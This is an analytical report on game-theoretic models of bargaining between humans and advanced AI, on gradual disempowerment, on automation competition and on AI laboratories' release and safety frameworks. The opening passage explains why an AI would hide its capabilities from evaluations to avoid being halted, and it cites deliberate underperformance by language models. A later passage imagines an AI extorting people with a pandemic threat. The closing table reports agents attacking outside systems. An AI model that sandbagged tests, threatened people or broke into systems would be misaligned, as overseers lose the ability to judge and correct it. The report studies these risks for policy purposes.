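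Mohseni recommends building ways to commit AI to future terms while humans can still halt deployment. The timing matters because the AI may later be able to outthink whoever enforces those terms.

Humans also have to know when to halt, and the threat of a halt can make this harder. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, and that continuing is worth 10 to the AI. If an evaluation would expose 60% of attempts to hide capability, hiding gives the AI a 40% chance of continuing, worth 4 on average. It will hide whenever the downside of hiding is less than 4. A caring AI has the same incentive, so hiding is not evidence that an AI is uncaring. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt shouldn't depend only on capability. The result assumes that highly capable systems are rare enough that humans will continue when an AI appears weak. It also assumes that an AI understands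 the consequences of its test results, though Mohseni notes that researchers have already made language models underperform deliberately.

### Who has the leverage?

So far, this report has treated humanity as a single party in the bargaining. If an AI needs chips and two identical regions can make them, neither region can charge much. Suppose each region has a payoff of 0.316 if it sells nothing. If one asks a price that would raise its payoff to 0.6, the other can win the sale by asking a price that would raise its own to 0.5. They can keep undercutting each other until the winner gets barely more than 0.316. This happens however badly the AI needs the chips, because it can buy them from either region.

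The regions could avoid this by selling together, as workers do through a union. A single company that controlled the only source would also have leverage, but other people would benefit only if it shared its gains. By the same reasoning, Cursor had some protection when OpenAI decided to stop supplying it, because Cursor could get models elsewhere.

Mohseni gives the example of a small elite, 5% of the population, that controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to give their payoff a weight of 0.81 to stay above their baseline, even when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because the example also assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and loses more if talks fail. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no care from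 the AI at an independence of 0.5. The example therefore gives more support to the idea that unequal bargaining positions matter than to the idea that control of chips must leave most people behind.

Many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling chips and data centres. Mohseni's last recommendation is to ask who would benefit from such control, as well as whether it would make AI safer.

### What Mohseni assumes

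The mathematics shows what follows if AI stops needing people, but doesn't show that it will. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable:

- it becomes more independent of humans
- the costs humans can impose on it shrink relative to what it can produce
- its bargaining power grows
- humans lose more if talks fail

The claim that AI would need to care about humans almost perfectly also assumes that the AI's goals can never be fully satisfied. The result about competing AI systems assumes that systems spread faster when they keep more resources.

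Each assumption could fail. AI might keep depending on people if new kinds of work for them keep appearing, and some AI systems might have limited wants. That dependence would be much more likely to end if machines could do everything people do, including running the supply chain for computers. Treating all AI systems as one party also leaves out competition between them for human partners. Mohseni shows that this competition can raise the human share to 1 − θ but no further, so it helps humans most while AI still needs them.

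### Could trade keep the relationship good?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful about trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose giving advanced AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as corporations can. They aim to protect humans, and their argument doesn't require AI to be conscious.

The argument starts with a buyer and a seller who can't rely on the law. If both keep their side of a bargain, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, that party gets 0 and the cheat gets 5. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they don't trade. An enforceable contract reduces the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2, and both then do best by keeping the bargain.

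A contract not to attack each other wouldn't work in the same way, because after a successful attack there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on a large number of small trades. Suppose trade with humans is worth 3 a year to an AI, while seizing their property would bring a single gain of 20. If the AI values each year's trade at 0.9 times the previous year's, trading forever is worth 30, so it does better by trading than by seizing the property. If the AI owned property, courts could also deter it with fines.

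Mohseni replies that trade protects people only while they have enough to offer. If the value of trade in this example fell to 1 a year, trading forever would be worth 10, less than seizure. Fines could still deter an AI if they were large relative to what it could produce, but somebody would have to enforce them. If the enforcer were another AI, humans would depend on how much it cared about them.

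Salib and Goldstein argue that people may remain useful for longer than many expect, even if AI is better than them at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could earn 100 from an hour of research, or spend that hour on an errand worth 10. It would do better to stick to research and pay a person up to 10 for the errand.

This argument shows that people could find work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. If a person needs 12 to cover food and housing, a wage of 10 isn't enough. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. An owner might have found some use for a spare horse, but the horse also had to be worth its feed. Unlike horses, people can own land and vote, but those advantages depend on institutions continuing to protect them.

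Salib and Goldstein also argue that mutual gains help avoid the danger of a rising power, in which the stronger side attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Yet in the two-period example, humans halted the transition even though both sides could have gained from continuing. Mutual gains therefore aren't enough, and humans also need reason to believe that the AI will keep sharing them after it becomes stronger. Legal rights could provide that reason while AI systems still need people or have cause to fear the courts. It is harder to see how legal rights would do so once neither is true, and Mohseni says that Salib and Goldstein exclude AI systems so capable that they need nothing from humans.

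In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) makes a similar case for giving AI systems legal rights, mainly those not yet powerful enough to take over the world. He imagines an AI with roughly human abilities that wants only to make paperclips. Stealing could get it deactivated, while earning money would let it buy more paperclips. Denying it any legal way to pursue its goal would give it a reason to deceive people. He also cites an earlier article by Fearon to argue that rational parties fight because bargaining fails, not simply because their aims differ.

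In the comments on Barnett's post, Steven Byrnes objected that a bargain can amount to extortion. An AI might demand money in return for not releasing a pandemic. People would rather pay than face the pandemic, so both sides prefer the deal to no deal. But the same AI, or another one, could demand more five minutes later.

Fearon's territory model supports this objection. It predicts peace under most conditions, including conditions where one side gradually loses everything. Barnett may be right that most AI systems would rather trade than fight, but that wouldn't show that the trades leave people better off than before. His argument is strongest for the period he mostly discusses, when the law can still punish an AI that makes threats.

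### If humans become cheap to keep

Economic growth could make a small share of resources enough for everyone. If human productivity rose to 100 in the model, people would need only 1% of resources to match their old payoff. An AI with an independence of 0.95 would concede up to 5%, giving people a payoff of 0.99. This assumes that 5% is also enough to keep human work and institutions going. Humans could therefore do very well even when the AI needed little from them. The outcome depends on whether the share people need shrinks faster than the AI's dependence on them.

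Mohseni accepts that growth lets people be satisfied with a smaller share of resources, but not that this gives an uncaring AI a reason to satisfy them. A fully independent AI that has nothing to fear from humans loses output on every unit of resources it leaves them, even if they need only 1% of the total.

Growth reduces how much the AI needs to care about humans. When the AI has a capability of 100, full independence and all the bargaining power, raising human productivity from 4 to 100 lowers the weight it must give humans from 0.99 to 0.73. The weight stays at 0.73 if productivity and capability keep rising at the same rate. Mohseni doubts that this can continue forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. That doubt is reasonable for the very long run, but modest care could still be enough for a long time.

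People may also want more than consumption. If they value being able to correct an AI, the AI has to give up more to satisfy them, because a correction might stop it from pursuing its goal. In Mohseni's model, the better people are at correcting the AI, the more it has to care about them before it will let them correct it. This holds even for an AI with limited wants, though its care for them wouldn't need to be nearly perfect.

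### When the stronger party is the owner

The software a hospital buys today doesn't negotiate for a share of the world's resources, but the model can also describe AI that remains a tool. The second party is then whoever controls the AI. Independence measures how well those people can manage without other people's work, and α measures how much they care about everyone else.

This version is closer to the decisions hospitals and governments face now, and it doesn't require machines with goals of their own. A hospital's doctors might agree to train an AI system on their work in return for shorter shifts. The hospital could then need fewer doctors, which would leave those who remained in a weaker position the next time they negotiated their hours. They might accept longer shifts because the alternative was losing their jobs.

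Unlike the AI in the model, owners have to obey laws, compete for customers and live among the people affected. These limits could keep everyone else above their starting baseline for a long time, but some may weaken as companies and governments need fewer people.

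## Competition and costs that fall on outsiders

The owners of AI systems compete with each other as well as bargaining with everyone else. When one firm adopts AI, its rivals can lose out without having a say in the decision, and they can then harm the first firm by adopting AI themselves. A whole industry can end up worse off this way, even if every firm foresees it.

### Five firms

Suppose five firms are deciding whether to buy an AI system, and each firm that buys gains 3 and makes each of the other four lose 1. If k of its rivals have bought the system, a firm gets 3 − k by buying and −k by refusing, so buying is always better by 3.

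| Firms that have adopted | Payoff of each adopter | Payoff of each firm that has refused | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | −1 | – | −5 |

The first firm to adopt gains at its rivals' expense, while the last only limits its losses. A firm's payoff from refusing starts at 0 but falls to −4 if all its rivals adopt. Other firms' steps lower this payoff, whereas in the earlier example the hospital's own steps lowered it.

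Once all five firms have adopted the system, each is at −1 but would be worse off without it. A researcher who asked each firm whether adopting had helped it would get five positive answers and could easily conclude that the technology had been good for the industry.

The supplier also gains from each sale. If its profit is 0.5 per sale, the buyer and the supplier together gain 3.5 each time, while the other four firms together lose 4. After five sales, the supplier has gained 2.5 and the five firms have lost a total of 5.

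As with the Ithaca railway, foresight alone doesn't help, because a firm that can predict every outcome in the table still does better by adopting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and rivalry among AI laboratories may have the same structure.

The firms could agree not to adopt, but the agreement's members would come out ahead only if all five joined. If four joined, each would give up 3 and save only 3 from the other three not adopting. Even if all five joined, any one of them could gain 3 by breaking its promise.

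Repetition makes the agreement easier to keep. Suppose the payoffs recur every year and the other firms respond to a breach by adopting a year later. A firm that breaks the agreement gets 3 in the first year and −1 every year after that, so it does better to keep the agreement if it values each year at more than three quarters of the year before. If the other firms take two years to notice a breach, that threshold rises to about 87%.

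Adoption that leaves the five firms worse off can still benefit society as a whole. If rivals lose 1 because the adopter cuts its prices, customers may gain more than the firms lose. Suppose each adoption saves customers 2. Five adoptions would then leave the firms down by 5 and customers up by 10, which is how competition is supposed to work. Adoption harms society only if total losses exceed total gains, so the source of the losses matters.

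### When fewer people check the work

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, the losses come from errors that users pass on to each other. Each user either checks the AI's work when the stakes call for it or delegates, accepting the work with little scrutiny. A user who delegates while everyone else checks does best, because they save effort and can still rely on other people's work. But if everyone delegates, they all do worse than if they had all checked.

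In the model, the value of delegating when n people do it is P(n)/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort it takes to get them, and r is the benefit each person gets from one more person working in the same way. The rn term comes from Arthur's model of increasing returns. Unlike in Arthur's model, quality falls as n grows. In the formula it falls from the start, but according to the accompanying explanation it may rise at first and fall only past a threshold.

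Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people face this choice. Delegating takes 1 unit of effort and produces work of quality 10 − 0.08n. With r at 0.02, delegating is worth 10 − 0.06n. Checking takes 2 units of effort and produces work of quality 12 − 0.08n, because even careful people inherit some of other people's errors. If we ignore any benefit from checking the same way others do, checking is worth 6 − 0.04n.

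If everyone checks, each person gets 6. The first person to delegate gets almost 10. Once everyone delegates, each person gets only 4, but anyone who went back to checking would get about 2.

If r were 0.1 instead, delegating would be worth 10 + 0.02n, and each would get 12 if everyone delegated. So the problem arises only if the damage from spreading errors outweighs the benefit of working in the same way. The model is conceptual and includes no data on which is larger.

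Better outcomes are also possible. A minority may keep checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand the work, or institutions may require people to disclose their use of AI and record their sources. In a small team, agreeing on such a standard may be enough, because everyone wants the same product to succeed. In a large profession, one person's checking has little effect on the overall result, so rules with penalties are more likely to be needed.

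### Laying off other firms' customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model what happens when firms replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the wages it saves, but the workers then have less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

The five-firm example is a simple case of this model. Suppose each firm has one worker, paid 5, whose job AI could do for 1. Suppose also that workers spend their whole wage on the industry's products and can't replace that income if they lose their jobs. A firm that automates saves 4, but the industry loses 5 in sales. If the five firms share that loss equally, the firm that automated gains 3 overall and each of the others loses 1.

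In the full model, each of N firms chooses what share of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the firm s but reduces the industry's sales by ℓ, and the firm bears only ℓ/N of that loss. The loss is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of their income that workers spend in the industry, and η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits.

Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it, at a rate set by k. Each firm makes the most profit by automating a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, whatever its rivals do. The firms' combined profit is highest when each automates a share (s − ℓ)/k.

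One of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations has seven firms. AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. With the wage and k both set to 1, s is 0.7, ℓ is 0.35, and the formulas give these results.

| | No automation | Best for the firms together | What the firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
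| Change in profit per original job | 0 | +0.061 | +0.016 |
| Workers' income per original job | 1 | 0.755 | 0.545 |

Competition eliminates almost three quarters of the profit the firms could have gained, but they still end up slightly better off than before AI. Workers end up much worse off than before. If workers who lost their jobs recovered no pay, the firms would automate 63% of jobs and their profits would also fall below the starting level.

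An agreement between some of the firms helps only partly. If four of the seven acted together, they would automate 50% of their jobs while the other three stayed at 65%. Workers could use AI agents to bargain for severance pay, which would make layoffs more expensive and give workers more to spend. But much of the remaining loss falls on the owners of rival firms, who aren't part of those negotiations.

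A tax of 0.3 on each automated job would reduce automation at every firm to 35%, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax of this kind fully corrects the problem. They also show that firms would automate too little if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, because most of the workers' extra spending would go to each firm's rivals.

The trap may well be less harmful than its name suggests. In the basic model, the industry produces as much as before and prices fall until everything sells, so firms and workers can lose money without society having fewer goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure profits and wages in money, which leaves out what customers gain from lower prices.

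Workers in most industries are also unlikely to spend half their income on what their own industry makes. A bank clerk, for example, probably doesn't spend half her salary on banking. The assumption is more reasonable for the economy as a whole, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem because layoffs reduce spending everywhere. But governments can also increase spending across the whole economy. In the model, that would raise profits and leave the incentive to automate unchanged.

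In the model, profits fall as firms lay off large numbers of workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that such a fall would require faster and larger displacement than had happened when they wrote, and they describe their result as a vulnerability, not a current crisis. They cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those roles unnecessary. The case is some evidence that firms have an incentive to automate, but not that their layoffs cause other firms to lose customers.

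### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In the layoff trap, firms suffer because they still need people as customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if firms, governments and cultures stopped needing people at all.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

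If AI takes over the work, both reasons become weaker. A strike has little effect on an employer that can replace the strikers with software. For this to happen, people and institutions only need to keep choosing the cheaper or more capable option. No AI system has to seek power or disobey its users.

Most people can buy what they need because employers pay them for their work. Earlier machines usually took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI could eventually do almost all cognitive work. Firms that insisted on close human supervision would then lose to firms that didn't. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take over, which would make human workers scarcer and speed up the switch to AI. Money would increasingly go to whoever owned or controlled the AI, and firms would produce more of what those buyers wanted.

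Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that gets 90% of its revenue from taxing people's work could lose up to that much in a general strike. If taxes on AI companies came to provide 80% of its revenue, it could lose no more than 20%. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but this check would disappear if machines replaced them. A government that passed up AI revenue and automated forces might fall behind its rivals.

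Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Losing the need to tax people may therefore do less damage where institutions are already strong.

Their argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually run out of them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could remove that limit. An early, mostly harmless example is Sydney, an erratic persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then reproduce the persona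 with little prompting.

Changes in one area can speed up changes in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against restrictions and winning over the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. Weaker restrictions then increase its profits.

Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy what they wanted, but they would depend for their living on a government that needed them less than before. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control of their future, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

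Kulveit and colleagues' account and the layoff trap predict different things. If AI owners spent enough to replace what laid-off workers used to spend, firms would escape the trap but have less reason to make what most people want. Falling profits during mass layoffs would support Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff trap, while rising profits and a shrinking share of spending by ordinary households would fit Kulveit and colleagues' account better.

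### What researchers have measured

Most of the case for gradual disempowerment is argument supported by historical comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and of major company decisions, how much popular culture people create themselves, and how complicated laws become. They don't report measurements of these trends. They also leave open the point at which human influence becomes critically weak, so readers can't tell from their argument how close that point is.

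The economic figures they do give predate any such change. Consumer spending is around 70% of the American economy, and workers' share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. A large, lasting fall in either would be evidence for their view, although it could take years to appear in national averages.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring disempowerment directly, by studying many real conversations with AI assistants. It found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and users seemed to follow these scripts word for word. Some users also treated the AI as an authority. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

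People who leave feedback may not be typical users, and the study concerns individuals. Someone who lets a chatbot write a difficult message to a relative has given up some control over that decision but hasn't lost any influence over the economy or the government. The study is a reason to watch how people use AI, but it is only weak evidence about what will happen to institutions.

Researchers also need a clearer definition of what they are trying to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework, even for military AI alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a partial framework that scores human influence from 0 to 1. Under this framework, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and permanently lose any realistic way to restore it. A low score in one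 year therefore wouldn't establish permanent disempowerment, and heavy dependence on AI needn't lead to disempowerment.

### Would loyal AI advisers help?

Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposals, but don't think that making each AI system loyal to its user is enough. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, they might notice the danger and agree on how to avoid it. But a perfectly loyal adviser would tell each of the five firms to adopt, because adopting is better for that firm whatever the others do.

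AI advisers could still help the firms enforce an agreement. Suppose the firms can impose a fine of 5 on any firm that secretly adopts. Cheating gains a firm 3, so the fine deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above 60%. If advisers raised that chance from 50% to 70%, the expected fine would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 and the agreement would hold. But if they also made adoption equally easier to hide, the chance would stay at 50% and the agreement would fail.

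So the objection depends on whether AI makes promises easier to enforce or to evade. Like the argument for trade between humans and AI, it is strongest while people still have something to offer.

### Voters and owners in charge

People may also keep control because the law gives it to them. Shareholders can dismiss managers, voters can replace governments, and both can tell AI systems what to do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could keep these rights and still lose most of their influence. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. They would still cast the deciding votes, but would have little basis for departing from the AI's advice.

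Using their authority can also be expensive for owners. Each of the five firms can refuse AI, but the last one to refuse ends at −4. Kulveit and colleagues also point to England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Voters have an advantage over individual owners because a legislature can bind all five firms at once. If a law made adopting cost more than 3, every firm would refuse and stay at 0. This makes formal control valuable, provided voters use it while governments still have to listen to them. It is less useful between countries, since no world legislature can bind them all. If some countries held back and others didn't, the strongest economies might end up where people had the least influence.

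### A smaller share of a larger economy

People can lose relative power without becoming poorer. Suppose they direct 90% of an economy of 100 units. If the economy grows to 2,000 units and their share falls to 10%, the resources they direct rise from 90 units to 200. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live well in such a world, but still consider it an enormous loss because humanity could no longer decide how most resources were used.

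People can reasonably disagree about how bad disempowerment would be. Most people today have almost no individual influence over the direction of civilisation, and many of them live good lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the judgement depends partly on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

People's prosperity could also be less secure than it looks from the totals. If everyone in the example spends the same fraction of their resources on land, people's share of the land falls from 90% to 10%. They have more of the goods that technology makes cheaper, but less of things like land, whose supply it can't increase. As in bargaining between humans and AI, a relative loss becomes an absolute one if people can no longer afford the land, food and energy they need. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen, but don't estimate how likely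 it is.

### Where is the opposition?

Jedlička doubts that people would accept any of this quietly. Textile workers in England smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike over AI, and Hollywood's writers demanded rules on its use when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

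Jedlička thinks expectations matter as well. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, and a widespread belief that AI will take away people's power could also change how they act. They might restrict AI long before it could replace most of them, or society might split between those who make their living from AI and those who have lost their jobs to it. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", because people's expectations of advanced AI would cause it.

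He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government has tighter control over companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is global and permanent, so they need to explain why it would happen in every major country, or why the exceptions couldn't last. They mainly point to competition between states, but they don't show that it would overcome all these differences.

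These are fair criticisms of how Kulveit and colleagues argue from weaker incentives to permanent disempowerment. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and says that his historical comparisons aren't meant as predictions. The writers' strike also worked because studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. Resistance may therefore be common and still fail if people organise only after employers and governments no longer need them.

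## Release decisions at AI laboratories

Competition also affects how AI laboratories decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Some compare the new model with models that people can already use, and ask how much risk it adds. Each release in a long series can pass that test while the total risk keeps growing.

### Fifteen small additions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI systems already in use create a 1% chance of a severe accident each year. A rule allows any release that adds at most 0.5 percentage points to that chance. Three laboratories then release five models each, and every model adds 0.2 points. The rule allows all fifteen releases, and together they raise the yearly chance by 3 points, to 4%. The chance of at least one accident within ten years rises from about 10% to about 34%.

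A single release that added 3 points would have failed the rule. The rule allows the same increase spread over fifteen releases because each released model counts as part of the existing risk when a laboratory assesses the next one.

The increase could still be worthwhile if every release does society more good than expected harm. But the rule doesn't compare risks with benefits, and a laboratory's benefit can differ greatly from society's. Suppose a severe accident would cost society 1,000, so each release adds an expected cost of 2 a year. The release earns its laboratory 5 a year, but 4 of that comes from customers who leave rivals, and society gains only 1. Each release then leaves society worse off by 1 a year, and all fifteen by 15, even though each is profitable for its laboratory.

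### When a rival's model is already out

A laboratory can reply that it controls only its own releases. Suppose a model without safeguards would add 2 points to the yearly risk if nothing like it were available. A careful laboratory withholds it, but a rival then releases a similar one. The careful laboratory's model would now add only 0.3 points, because most people who would misuse it can already use the rival's. Continuing to withhold it would prevent 0.3 points of risk and give up all of the model's benefits. For one developer acting alone, added risk is therefore the right measure.

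The risk that one model adds, given the others already released, is the wrong measure for a group. Suppose three laboratories release models in turn, raising the risk by 2, then 0.3, then 0.3 points, or 2.6 in total. Each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would reduce the risk by only 0.3 points. Those reductions add up to 0.9, so no laboratory accounts for the other 1.7. One careless release created most of the risk, but removing the full 2.6 points would now require all three laboratories to withdraw their models.

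A group of developers would do better to limit the total, measured from a fixed starting point. If the limit in the first example were 1.5 points, the laboratories would have to stop after seven releases. They would also have to agree on who could make those seven, or each would have a reason to release early and use up the allowance.

### What the laboratories' rules allow

A laboratory's safety framework describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the laboratory should have in place before developing or releasing it. Anthropic published the first, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

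OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) all let the developer take rivals' models into account. The clauses that allow this set no numerical limit like the one in the example.

| Developer | Situation | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | "Adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
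| Google | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | Treat the risk that its own release adds as "likely low" | The clause adds none |
| Anthropic | Risk from AI across the industry is high | Argue that its own systems add relatively little | It must explain the comparison with rivals and the benefits of continuing; its board and a separate trust must approve if the argument plays a major role |

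When OpenAI published its framework, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the company's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause's conditions make it stricter than that sentence suggests, but they don't stop standards from falling. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, two laboratories are at 8, and a newcomer releases a model at 2. If both laboratories followed OpenAI's rule, they could drop to 3 as long as each judged that its own change barely affected the overall risk. They couldn't go below the newcomer's level, so the least careful developer would determine how far the others could fall.

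OpenAI's ordinary safety reviews also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's release can therefore influence a decision even if OpenAI doesn't formally lower its requirements, which it would have to announce.

When OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on legal requirements in May 2026, it confirmed that the April 2025 framework was still its foundation for managing severe risks. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

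Google's clause covers only misuse of a model by people. For risks from AI that speeds up AI research or acts against its developers' intentions, Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the things it considers before deployment. Google also acknowledges that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Limited accountability matters more for a clause about added risk than for most clauses, because a company has an interest in finding that its own release adds little risk.

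### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept risks below acceptable levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause, whether or not its rivals did. But it had also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

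Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment in February. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

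In the terms used earlier, the old pledge was a plan for a resolute chooser, because Anthropic had written it and could rewrite it. It didn't bind Anthropic as the ropes bound Odysseus to the mast.

In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in narrow circumstances. It must have, or be about to have, a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. It must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then hold back until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The promise can therefore lapse when a rival catches up, even if the model is no safer. Anthropic adds that it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

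Anthropic's argument has some merit. In the example with three unsafe models, a laboratory that withdrew alone would remove 0.3 points of risk and might lose its influence over the other two. But every laboratory can make the same argument, and each probably thinks of itself as one of the careful ones. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to report the absolute level of risk even when its own contribution is small. Readers of those reports could then see the risk rise from 1% to 4%, although nothing in the policy would automatically stop the increase.

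Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all competitors with the most advanced models can show they have contained catastrophic risk. If two laboratories both make this kind of promise, they may stay careful when each can inspect the other, but when neither can, both may release models with weak safeguards without breaking their promises.

OpenAI has complained that when it paused training for safety reasons, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its proposed remedy, from around the start of December 2026, is a set of shared limits on how capable models may be. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit.

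A limit of this kind doesn't rise just because a rival releases a stronger model, so it avoids the drift in the fifteen-release example. The drift could return if the companies kept raising the limit by small amounts, and OpenAI wants it to be adjustable. Measurement is a more immediate problem. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI published.

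### The case for releasing in stages

Laboratories often defend gradual release as a safety measure. They argue that it gives schools, employers and governments time to adapt to each modest advance, and that faults are discovered while fewer people depend on the system and it can do less damage.

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two computer science graduates had published their own model of about the same size, so holding back the original prevented less harm than it would have in February.

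OpenAI now also divides the work before release into stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes training and testing a model in isolated environments, then letting employees use it for practical work, and only then offering it to outsiders. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At first, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, while it is still unsure how the model behaves. As the model gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on limits built into the systems around it.

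A small release can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of finding it. A release to 10,000 people who have ten conversations each should produce about ten cases, which may be enough for the developer to notice and fix the fault. Releasing straight to 100 million people would produce about 100,000 cases with the same number of conversations per person.

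This works best for faults that appear quickly and affect the person using the system. It works much less well for harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of skill that researchers looked for among endoscopists. Other harms appear only once many people use the system. In the earlier example of delegation and checking, a trial with 1% of users could look like a complete success.

Gradual release can also weaken the added-risk rule. A laboratory that went straight to its most capable model might add 3 points of risk and fail. If it reaches the same model through many small improvements, each may pass. The small steps are still useful if somebody learns from them and is prepared to refuse the next one. Otherwise, they mainly make a large increase in risk easier to approve.

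### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or postponed work they had planned or begun. These decisions are some evidence about whether laboratories can reverse a step.

| Developer | What stopped | When | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its AI agents had attacked another company's systems in July |
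| Anthropic | Its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | It had disclosed a month earlier that its models broke into outside systems during tests |
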